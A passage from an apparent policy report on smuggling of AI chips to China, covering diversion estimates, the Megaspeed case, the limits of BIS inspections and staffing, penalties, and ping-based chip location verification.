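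Tavenner compares the 450,000 chips to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is about what xAI owned at the end of 2025. If a single Chinese developer had all these chips, it could compete with a leading American developer.

There is no public evidence that any developer does. The orders that reporters and C4ADS found were mostly for dozens, hundreds or a few thousand chips, and the buyers included universities and an electrical appliance company. The evidence therefore supports the "pool" part of premise 4 better than the "divert" part. But smaller clusters are useful too. Even if investigators detected half of all smuggling, they missed 150,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough for 20 clusters of 7,500, each of which could, in under nine months, do as much computation as GPT-5's training used.

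### How reliable are the estimates?

The three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled the resale part of its estimate on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, the error partly carries over to the other two estimates.

The detection rate has the weakest basis. Epoch AI drew on estimates that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It chose a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling, such as drugs, because catching one chip smuggler can expose years of earlier deals. That is a sensible reason to use financial crime as the model, but it doesn't show that chip smuggling is similar enough to tax evasion to have the same detection rate.

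Investigators may also detect a different share of smuggled chips than of smuggling cases. If large schemes are easier to notice, investigators could miss most smugglers and still find most of the chips, and Epoch AI's total would be too high. The New York case is a reason for caution about that assumption, since a scheme involving billions of dollars allegedly ran for years.

Sceptics can also cite a 2025 estimate by former Biden administration officials that there were only about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in China. That figure is hard to reconcile with the New York indictment, which implies that about 16,000 chips went there in a few weeks that spring. The officials may have had classified information, but they may also have counted only the chips the government had detected.

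None of these estimates covers 2026. Incentives have changed since the period they cover, because BIS has begun to consider licences for H200s and prosecutors have broken up several large operations. Epoch AI considered it unclear how smuggling would change.

A more immediate problem is that Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. Two cases, Super Micro with about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed with about 111,000, account for nearly 90% of the computing power in its list of allegations. Epoch AI treated them as separate because reports indicated that Megaspeed had other suppliers, but the December 2026 indictment alleges that some of the Super Micro orders were for Megaspeed. If the overlap were complete, the 150,000 H100-equivalents in the calculation above would fall to about 110,000, and the total at a detection rate of one quarter would fall from 600,000 to about 440,000.

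## The Megaspeed case

If sellers and governments monitor foreign buyers of AI chips at all, they should monitor the largest ones best. C4ADS cites reports by Bloomberg and *The New York Times* that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in South-East Asia.

Nvidia has inspected Megaspeed's equipment, and authorities in the United States, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia have investigated the company, but nobody has publicly established how many of its chips reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and US prosecutors have not charged it with a crime.

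### Who controlled the company

Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, according to a Bloomberg article that Free Malaysia Today (2026) reprinted. A company that new has no accounts or trading history to check, so Nvidia may have relied on what it knew of the founder or of an earlier business. An earlier business could also explain why the reported imports begin in 2022.

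By October 2025 the Singaporean behind Megaspeed was Tan Yong Pong, but Cheong and Lim (2025), in *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY*, could not establish where he was. The address of an investment company he owned was a co-working space, where the receptionist had no record of the company. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China, but this did not prove that they do. Such ties would have brought Megaspeed under the US headquarters rule only if its ultimate parent was based in China.

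Accounts of Alice Huang's position also conflict. US prosecutors describe an unnamed "Owner-1" who stepped down as managing director in November 2023 but allegedly kept a leadership role. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) notes that this person's corporate history matches Huang's. The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, calls her the chief executive as of June 2025. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Around August 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official that she was "not as important" in the company as she claimed.

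US officials also suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Whether or not that is true, a know-your-customer check should first establish who controls the customer, and who controlled Megaspeed was still in dispute three years after Nvidia approved it.

### The inspections and the ban

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to the joint statement. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, between six and 17 months after the investigation began, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The two departments did not say what the agents found.

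Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in the same month. Mollman reports that Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had inspected the company's data centres and got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Refusing to sell to a customer that hides its equipment is a sensible use of a supplier's power. But Nvidia's decision came within weeks of Commerce's request for records, which may have influenced it as much.

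In mid-November 2025, however, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks of Megaspeed's stock had found nothing out of place. It also said it had asked US officials whether it had to stop supplying the company, and they had said no. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares these statements with Nvidia's later account of a ban in June. The accounts could both be true if the ban was voluntary and later inspections covered the unopened boxes. But anyone relying on the November statement would have assumed that Nvidia was satisfied with Megaspeed and still supplying it.

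Jensen Huang also had a conflict of interest. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang and testified that it continued after the ban. He says he never gave her sensitive information, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law. Nothing public shows that the affair influenced the inspections, but it is a good reason not to leave checks on a customer to the company that profits from the sales.

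### The 50,000 missing chips

An inventory check compares the chips on site with a list of the chips that should be there. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 too low. Megaspeed's later Malaysian imports had a declared value of about $45,000 per chip. At that price, the 50,000 uncounted chips would be worth $2.2 billion, nearly half of the reported total. Older chips cost less, so the true value is probably lower.

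An incomplete list can make an inspection look successful. Suppose a company has bought 130,000 chips, but the inspector's list contains only 80,000. If the inspector finds all 80,000, the inspection will look successful even though the inspector hasn't located the other 50,000.

The missing chips may have been outside China. In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found. Storing large numbers of expensive chips in warehouses is odd for a cloud business, though a company waiting for data-centre space might have to.

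The list of sites was also doubtful. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Perhaps the equipment had moved, or another company had rented the space. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

The ban did not stop the imports either. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, in November 2025, five months after the ban. Nvidia says the ban remains in force and that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed only parts and replacement components. The November imports seem too large to be spare parts, but a server maker or middleman could have bought the chips before June, or without telling Nvidia who would receive them.

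The shipment amounted to about 40,000 H100-equivalents, since a GB300 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 at 8 bits. That is twice Parshall's estimate for a very large two-year training run. The chips would fill about 244 racks and draw more than 30 megawatts. If they were all in one building, it would probably be visible in satellite images, but the images would not show that the chips belonged to a company Nvidia had stopped supplying.

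### Orders in other companies' names

US prosecutors allege that Megaspeed got servers without appearing on the order. In April 2025 Wally Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder awaiting trial in New York, allegedly texted the Chinese businessman Sam Shao to thank him "for bringing big business". According to Farrell's account of the indictment, Liaw then told a broker to use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed. At eight GPUs each, the servers would contain more than 8,000 chips. Liaw denies the charges, and the Korea Times reports that officials call Shao a fugitive.

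If the allegation is true, a list of banned customers would not have caught this order, because it was placed in the name of a Japanese company. Jensen Huang testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of its "customer's customer's customer". The alleged order fits that description, since Nvidia sold to the server maker, which sold to the front company, which sold to Megaspeed. But Nvidia knew Megaspeed directly, having approved the company and inspected its data centres. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026.

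Prosecutors say Shao also paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that the customers allegedly included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. The December 2026 indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. It does not charge Alice Huang or accuse Nvidia of taking part, and Nvidia says it is cooperating.

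### Four governments, four partial inquiries

Singapore's police and customs officers began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations in server purchases, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. A year later they concluded that there was too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, an outcome that leaves open where the servers went. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore warned her and barred her from returning.

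Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary early in 2026, after a request from the FBI. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) cites an anonymous senior Indonesian official who said police found server racks but no GPUs. The racks appeared never to have been unpacked or used. The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet.

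The search is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it is unclear from the official's account whether the police searched both of the subsidiary's sites. Its registered address is on the fifth floor of a Jakarta office building, where nobody would expect a large cluster, but it also rents space in a data centre on an industrial estate 45 kilometres away. A private jet could carry an urgent consignment, but cargo planes or ships are much more plausible for most of Megaspeed's hardware. An eight-GPU server weighs about 130 kilograms, so $1 billion worth would weigh nearly 500 tonnes.

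Malaysia has its own inquiry into a Megaspeed subsidiary. The country's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was working with Singapore and the United States on stronger safeguards.

There are two accounts of why the American inquiry passed from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Commerce stopped its work after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to a request from Justice. The joint statement is closer to the second account, since it says that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 check, but both accounts could be true.

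Referring a case to prosecutors is normal and does not necessarily mean that anyone suppressed it. But a criminal case takes time to build, while a trade restriction can stop new shipments as soon as it takes effect. The US government did not blacklist Megaspeed and several related companies until late November 2026, 17 months after officials had visited. The 17,544 GB300s arrived in Malaysia during those 17 months.

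Megaspeed said on 12 November 2026 that it took its export obligations "extremely seriously" and had hired an American law firm to fully inventory its GPUs. The audit could answer many of the open questions if the lawyers start from suppliers' invoices and customs records, but starting from Megaspeed's own list could repeat the mistake in Nvidia's count.

### The rack in Shanghai

The best public evidence that chips reached China comes from loan documents. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Chinese records listed the serial numbers of a 72-GPU GB300 rack. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited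 to ordinary commercial cooperation".

Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, then checked its sales and found that the serial numbers matched a machine it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, as described in TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the rack had reached China. It also believed it had later made smaller shipments to the same customer.

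Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that Gigabyte described the rack in Shanghai as a licensed sample for Malaysia. A sale to a genuinely Malaysian company needed no US licence at that time, so Gigabyte may have meant a Taiwanese licence. Either way, a licence to send a machine to Malaysia does not permit anyone to send it on to Shanghai.

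Gigabyte's serial number match makes it very likely that at least one restricted system reached China, because even a borrower pledging a machine it does not have would need a genuine serial number. The match does not show that the rack ever belonged to Megaspeed. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, although trade records show that a Gigabyte unit supplied Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

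Reuters had reported days earlier that companies linked to Alice Huang used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to secure financing, and that much of it was registered at the same Shanghai site. The $270 million equals about 6% of Megaspeed's reported imports, but it cannot be used to estimate how much Megaspeed diverted, because some of the equipment may be legal and some may have come from other suppliers.

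Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert its servers. It had the serial number and the buyer's name from the day of the sale, but made the connection only after journalists found the rest of the evidence in China. At the end of November 2026, Gigabyte said no American official had contacted it.

### Which signals existed

| What one might see | Signal | Who had it | How long action took |
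|---|---|---|---|
| The building | Unused racks and no GPUs in Indonesia | Indonesian police, early 2026 | Most of a year until the blacklisting |
| The chips | Imports after Nvidia's ban; the serial number of the Shanghai rack | Malaysian customs; Gigabyte | About a year until the blacklisting; about a year until Gigabyte traced the rack |
| The user | Unclear ownership and control | Nvidia and Singapore's authorities, in part | About three years from Nvidia's approval to the blacklisting |
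| The work | Logs of what customers ran | Megaspeed and its customers, if they kept any | No known action |

Megaspeed rented space in other companies' data centres, so outsiders had no Megaspeed building to look for. Visits could help only if the visitors knew which rooms to enter and how many chips to expect. Records of the chips were much better evidence, but they were scattered among Nvidia, its partners, customs offices and a Chinese loan register. Bloomberg made progress by comparing records that nobody had been required to combine.

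Ownership was the earliest warning, since anyone approving a four-day-old company could have asked who was behind it before the first chip shipped. Knowing what the chips were used for would have helped least. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent Megaspeed's chips from abroad, so even perfect logs from a data centre in Malaysia might have recorded nothing illegal. The chips that mattered most had gone to China, where no American official could ask for the logs.

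## Inspections, and the agency that must carry them out

The BIS agents who visited Megaspeed in June 2025 were making an end-use check, the agency's main way of finding out whether exported goods are where they should be. Glueck's claim that nobody could divert many chips without getting caught would be easier to believe if these checks were frequent and hard to fool.

### How an end-use check works

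BIS makes two kinds of check. In a pre-licence check, officials investigate the buyer before anything ships. In a post-shipment verification, they go to see the goods after delivery. In an audit of how BIS enforces its controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) sets out the usual steps:

1. A specialist searches shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for risky shipments.
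2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and officials arrange the visit through the US embassy.
3. An export control officer goes to the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence such as photographs.
4. The specialist records the results and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
5. If the check went badly, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list and may open an investigation.

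A "favourable" rating means the buyer is using the goods as the rules require. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or could not be found.

BIS agents can execute search warrants in the United States, but in Malaysia they can inspect a company only with its cooperation and, in practice, the host government's consent. BIS can punish a refusal by placing the company on its public Unverified List, which makes further American exports harder to obtain. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that wants more chips, but not to a shell company that has already sent its servers to China.

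Even a successful check proves only that an officer saw certain machines on a certain day. Someone could move the machines the next morning, and seeing them does not show who is using them remotely.

The first step also works poorly for AI chips. Servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia before November 2026 usually left no US paperwork to search, so the specialist could learn of them only from intelligence or a tip.

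### Checking thirty servers

No inspector can examine every chip in a large cluster, but a random sample can be surprisingly effective. Suppose an operator has bought 1,000 servers and secretly sent 100 of them to China. An inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those servers. Each has a 90% chance of still being there, so the chance of finding nothing wrong is:

0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

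The inspector would therefore catch this operator about 96% of the time.

Now suppose that decoys or false records hide 90 of the 100 missing servers. Only ten in the 1,000 would appear to be missing, and the chance of finding nothing wrong becomes:

0.99^30 ≈ 0.74

The same inspection would now miss the diversion about three times in four. The inspector would have to check about 260 servers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

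The Super Micro defendants allegedly passed audits with dummy equipment, according to Kozlowskyj's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). An inspector who only counted boxes would not detect this kind of substitution.

Serial numbers make deception harder, provided the inspector gets the list from the manufacturer rather than the operator. The inspector should also read the number electronically from the chip, because anyone can move a sticker from one case to another. Even then, sampling from the list won't find chips that are missing from it, and Nvidia's count for Megaspeed left out some of the purchases.

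The inspector could go further by switching on each selected server and giving it a calculation that a real GPU would finish in a known time. An empty case would fail, and a cheaper chip would be too slow. Testing all 30 servers at once would be best, because otherwise the operator might secretly pass every calculation to the same working machine. If the test exposes every decoy, the chance of finding nothing wrong falls back to 4%.

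An operator could pass that test with genuine servers borrowed from another company, and the usual advance notice gives it time to borrow them. The host government may insist on notice, but the inspector can still wait until arrival to reveal which serial numbers the operator must produce. Visiting several of an operator's sites on the same day would also stop the operator from showing the same servers twice.

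*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a staff report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that BIS's travelling teams of two agents usually made 25 to 30 checks a week. At five or six checks a day, agents may have time to confirm that a company exists and has received a crate, but testing 30 servers in a working data centre would probably take most of a day.

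### BIS's money and staff

For most of its history BIS was a small agency with few inspectors. In late 2024 it had 11 export control officers in nine countries and one analyst in Canada, according to the Senate staff report. A travelling team visited countries outside the officers' areas only every two or three years.

BIS has grown since then, though by less than it wanted. *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reported a proposal of $303 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. Congress eventually provided $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). The figures for the enforcement unit come from congressional testimony by two BIS officials, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) and *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). The number of officers abroad in June 2025 comes from *BIS head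 defends budget hike request* (Axios, 2025).

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | Not given | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the agency's enforcement unit had more cases and leads than it could handle and should be "orders of magnitude larger". He was asking for money, which gave him a reason to say so, but the figures support him. The alleged purchases in the Super Micro case alone came to more than ten times BIS's 2026 budget.

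The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. All but 54 were post-shipment verifications. Officers stationed abroad made about 88% of the checks, or roughly 135 each if there were 12 of them. At that pace, 25 officers could make about 3,400 checks a year.

These checks cover everything BIS controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals. The totals do not separate AI chips from other goods, so an outsider cannot tell whether BIS made ten checks on AI chips or several hundred.

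Hiring more people would not fix BIS's outdated computer systems. The Senate investigators found that the main ones dated from 2006. One licensing database could miss a company if the user typed "Inc." where the record had "Incorporated". This seriously handicaps BIS against smugglers who set up new companies with slightly different names. BIS estimated that modernising its systems would cost $100 million, more than the enforcement unit's budget for 2025.

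### Unfinished checks

BIS has also struggled to complete the checks it orders. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. It found that 99 were still open, including 23 that had never taken place. BIS managers learned of this only from the audit.

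According to the same audit, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks in 2024, about one in 10,000. This ratio understates coverage because many exports are harmless or outside BIS's jurisdiction, as the agency pointed out in its reply to the Russia audit. But the export total also omits chips shipped directly from Taiwan to another Asian country, which may be the ones that most need checking.

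For the Russia audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's case system. Staff later produced more documents for 79 of these but found nothing for seven, not even the officer's report. Of 94 checks that officers could not complete, 15 had not led to an entry on the watch list, and one entry took nearly two years. A smuggler who turned an inspector away might therefore have faced no extra scrutiny on the next order.

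BIS accepted most of the recommendations in the two audits but refused to set an appropriate number of high-risk checks, arguing that a target would encourage staff to rush. That worry is reasonable, because 30 careful tests in one data centre may be more useful than 30 visits that go no further than the reception desk. Still, without some estimate of the coverage it needs, BIS will have trouble showing that it has enough inspectors.

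Political decisions also affect what happens after an inspection finds a problem. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, complained that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. She also said the Commerce Department had lost about 20% of its staff, though that figure does not show how many inspectors BIS lost.

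### When Congress ordered checks on supercomputers

The United States has tried mandatory inspections of powerful computers before. In 1997 exporters shipped several without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China, according to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* by GAO, Congress's auditor (now called the Government Accountability Office). In response, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling such computers to countries of concern. It also ordered the department to verify every such computer exported to those countries since 18 November 1997, whether or not the sale had needed a licence.

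The notices stopped few sales. GAO's September 1999 report *Export Controls* found that the government had allowed most of 938 proposed exports to go ahead without a licence.

The inspections soon fell behind. GAO reported that Commerce had completed 104 checks and still had 286 computers to verify, nearly two-thirds of them in China. All 104 were favourable, but one check still under way had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. Suspicious cases may well take longer to close, so a count of completed checks can make compliance look better than it is.

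An order from Congress also could not give inspectors access to computers in China. GAO told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in May 2000 that Commerce had not visited any of the computers that went there before a June 1998 agreement on checks between the two governments. GAO added that the visits could confirm where a computer was but, as officials usually conducted them, did not verify what it was doing.

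The task was easier then in some ways, because there were only hundreds of machines to find. In a few weeks of 2025, smugglers allegedly sent about 16,000 GPUs to China. The agency could not carry out an order to visit every AI server, but with more inspectors it might manage an order to inspect every foreign site above a certain size and check a random sample of servers at each. This would work best for Glueck's largest clusters and do little about chips spread among small buildings.

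### Help from outside BIS

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends keeping physical inspections for high-risk exports and using cheaper methods elsewhere. For example, an auditor could direct an employee with a camera through a data centre. This would save a flight, but an operator could stage the scene or fake the video with AI. Avellar also suggests that BIS accredit private auditors, which it does not do now. This would allow many more inspections. But an auditor chosen and paid by the operator would have a reason not to look closely, so BIS should assign the auditors itself and repeat some of their checks.

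Hidden trackers can follow a shipment between inspections. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had put them in some shipments of AI servers that seemed likely to be diverted to China. A tracker can reveal the warehouse where smugglers repack the goods, which may be more useful than the final address. But it follows only the box or server that contains it, and smugglers have a good opportunity to find it when they repack the servers. Investigators also have to suspect a shipment before they can track it.

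Informants can identify shipments that nobody suspected. A warehouse worker might see people changing labels, which no satellite would show, and an anonymous tip started Singapore's Aperia investigation. A Senate bill introduced in 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, proposed paying whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that resulted from their information. For a $100 million fine, the reward would be $10 million to $30 million, enough to tempt an insider such as a smuggler's accountant. But a share of a fine is worth nothing if the government cannot collect it, so such a scheme would probably work better against large manufacturers than against shell companies with no money.

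Intelligence agencies can trace payments and hidden owners, but they help BIS only irregularly, according to *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Chung, 2025). Chung, a former intelligence officer, proposed placing about ten intelligence specialists inside BIS, where they could help choose inspection sites and prepare declassified warnings for companies and allies. Companies may share less information with BIS if they think spies will read it, so Chung recommended keeping their compliance reports separate from intelligence work.

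Police in partner countries such as Singapore or Malaysia can search a building without the owner's consent, seize records and arrest people under their own laws, none of which American inspectors can do there. Their governments may also hold customs records that the United States lacks. BIS says that recent trade agreements require several countries to cooperate on enforcement, but a government that hopes to attract data centres may be reluctant to search them.

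### Do penalties deter smugglers?

BIS imposed or helped to obtain about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, over exports to a company on the Entity List.

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that this was too little to deter violators. He said the maximum for illegal arms exports is about $1.2 million per transaction. That comparison is relevant to small sales, but the maximum for a $100 million order of servers is already $200 million.

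Whether $200 million is enough depends on the profit and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million, spends $20 million on shipping and middlemen, and sells them in China for $180 million, leaving a profit of $60 million. If the smuggler keeps the proceeds but risks the maximum fine, the expected profit is:

$60 million − (chance of being fined × $200 million)

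Smuggling becomes unprofitable when the chance of a fine exceeds 30%. Epoch AI's central assumption was that investigators and journalists together detect 25% of smuggling. At that rate, the expected profit would still be $10 million even if every detected smuggler paid the full fine. Many would not pay, because they are in China or have moved the money. Confiscating the proceeds would make smuggling less attractive, but the government would first have to find the money.

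Prison may be a stronger deterrent for people within reach of American courts. The Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years if convicted. That should frighten an executive who lives and works in California much more than a broker who can stay in China.

Large fines work best on established companies, which can pay them and want to remain in business. Such fines could make server manufacturers vet their customers more carefully, especially if BIS punishes deliberate ignorance. BIS can already do this because the law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. But BIS told Senate investigators in 2024 that it had never brought a case on that basis.

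Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The enforcement unit brought in about three times its budget in fiscal 2025, by Peters's figures. But fines are a poor measure of success against smuggling, because an agent who spends a year tracing servers through insolvent front companies may keep thousands of GPUs out of China without collecting a fine.

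## Checking a chip's location remotely

BIS's inspectors can visit only a small share of the places that receive AI chips, but checks over the internet could reach far more of them. Researchers use "location verification" to mean any method of establishing where an exported chip is. The leading proposal is to time a signal's trip to the chip and back.

### How a ping check works

CSET calls this technique ping-based location verification, or a ping check for short. An early study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out the basic design. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.) The timing is done by a landmark, a trusted server at a known location:

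1. Before the sale, the manufacturer gives the chip a secret key that the owner cannot read. The verifier holds a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number it has never used before, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that chip, and the fresh number rules out a recorded answer.
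5. The elapsed time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds:

Maximum distance in km = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t*

If a chip that should be in Johor replies to a landmark in Singapore in 3 milliseconds, it is at most 300 km from the landmark. Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip must be outside China.

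The reply shows only that the chip is within 300 km of Singapore, an area that includes southern Malaysia and part of Sumatra, so it does not prove that the chip is in Johor. Even if the reply took half a millisecond, which sets a limit of 50 km, the chip could still be in Singapore, Johor or the Indonesian island of Batam. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside every landmark's circle. IAPS still puts the precision of such methods at between about 10 and 1,000 km, which is good enough to rule out a country but usually not to identify a building.

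### Adding delay and removing it

An owner can easily delay a reply by holding it back or sending it by a longer route, but this makes the chip seem farther from the landmark than it is. That does not help a smuggler who wants a chip in China to seem close to Singapore. Forwarding the challenge through a computer in Singapore would not help either, because that computer could not sign the reply itself, and the detour to the chip in China would take at least 20 milliseconds.

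A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is, because internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times further from Seoul. A reply that slow shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km, a range that covers the whole Earth.

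A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is outside a restricted country, but a slow one doesn't establish where it is. IAPS suggested a fixed time limit, beyond which the verifier would no longer assume that the chip was outside a restricted country. If network congestion delayed an honest operator's reply, the operator could try again, since one fast reply is enough.

Ping checks are easier to fool when the verifier wants to know a chip's actual position. Some schemes estimate the position from how long traffic normally takes to travel between known places. An owner can distort the estimate by delaying replies, or by using a private line that is faster than the ordinary internet. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. It is simpler to check only that a chip is outside China, and an owner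 would find that check much harder to cheat.

A private fibre line cannot beat the speed of light in fibre, but radio and satellite signals can, because they travel at about 300,000 km a second. A cautious verifier would therefore allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. This makes little difference in Singapore, but a lot near a border. The table assumes that the landmark is in the same city as the chip:

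| Chip's declared location | Place to rule out | Distance | Reply needed within, at fibre speed | Reply needed within, at the cautious limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

The landmark measures only the total delay, so each millisecond a chip spends computing its signature makes it seem 100 km farther away. An honest operator in Gdansk might never be able to reply in time. Based on limited experiments, IAPS thought the cautious limit might fail to clear chips quite close to a landmark more than half the time.

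### Stolen keys, missing servers and silent chips

The scheme works only if the secret key stays on the chip. If somebody extracted it from a chip in Shanghai, an ordinary computer in Singapore could sign the replies, and the landmark would record a fast and valid answer. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip, as a smuggler would have, might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but a verifier would have to tell millions of chips apart.

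Stealing keys may still be unprofitable for smugglers if they have to attack each chip separately, since a shipment of 16,000 GPUs would require 16,000 successful attacks. But a single flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would badly undermine the location checks. It is unclear from the public evidence which is more likely. Ping checks are therefore a more convincing safeguard against a reseller with a warehouse than against a government laboratory.

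The scheme also needs landmarks in the right places. IAPS estimated that a handful each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, each landmark might cover only one large city or a small region. Russia is a concern as well as China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

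Landmarks need protection too, because anyone who controls one can make it report false times. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted a machine's estimated position by about 700 km. Placing landmarks inside China would improve precision there but also put them within reach of the Chinese authorities.

The hardest case is a chip that never replies. A server in a crate can't answer a ping, so the check doesn't work during shipping and storage, when smugglers repack the hardware. Some honest owners also keep their machines off the internet for security. A smuggler in China can avoid the check entirely by never connecting the chip to a landmark, and the chip can still train a model.

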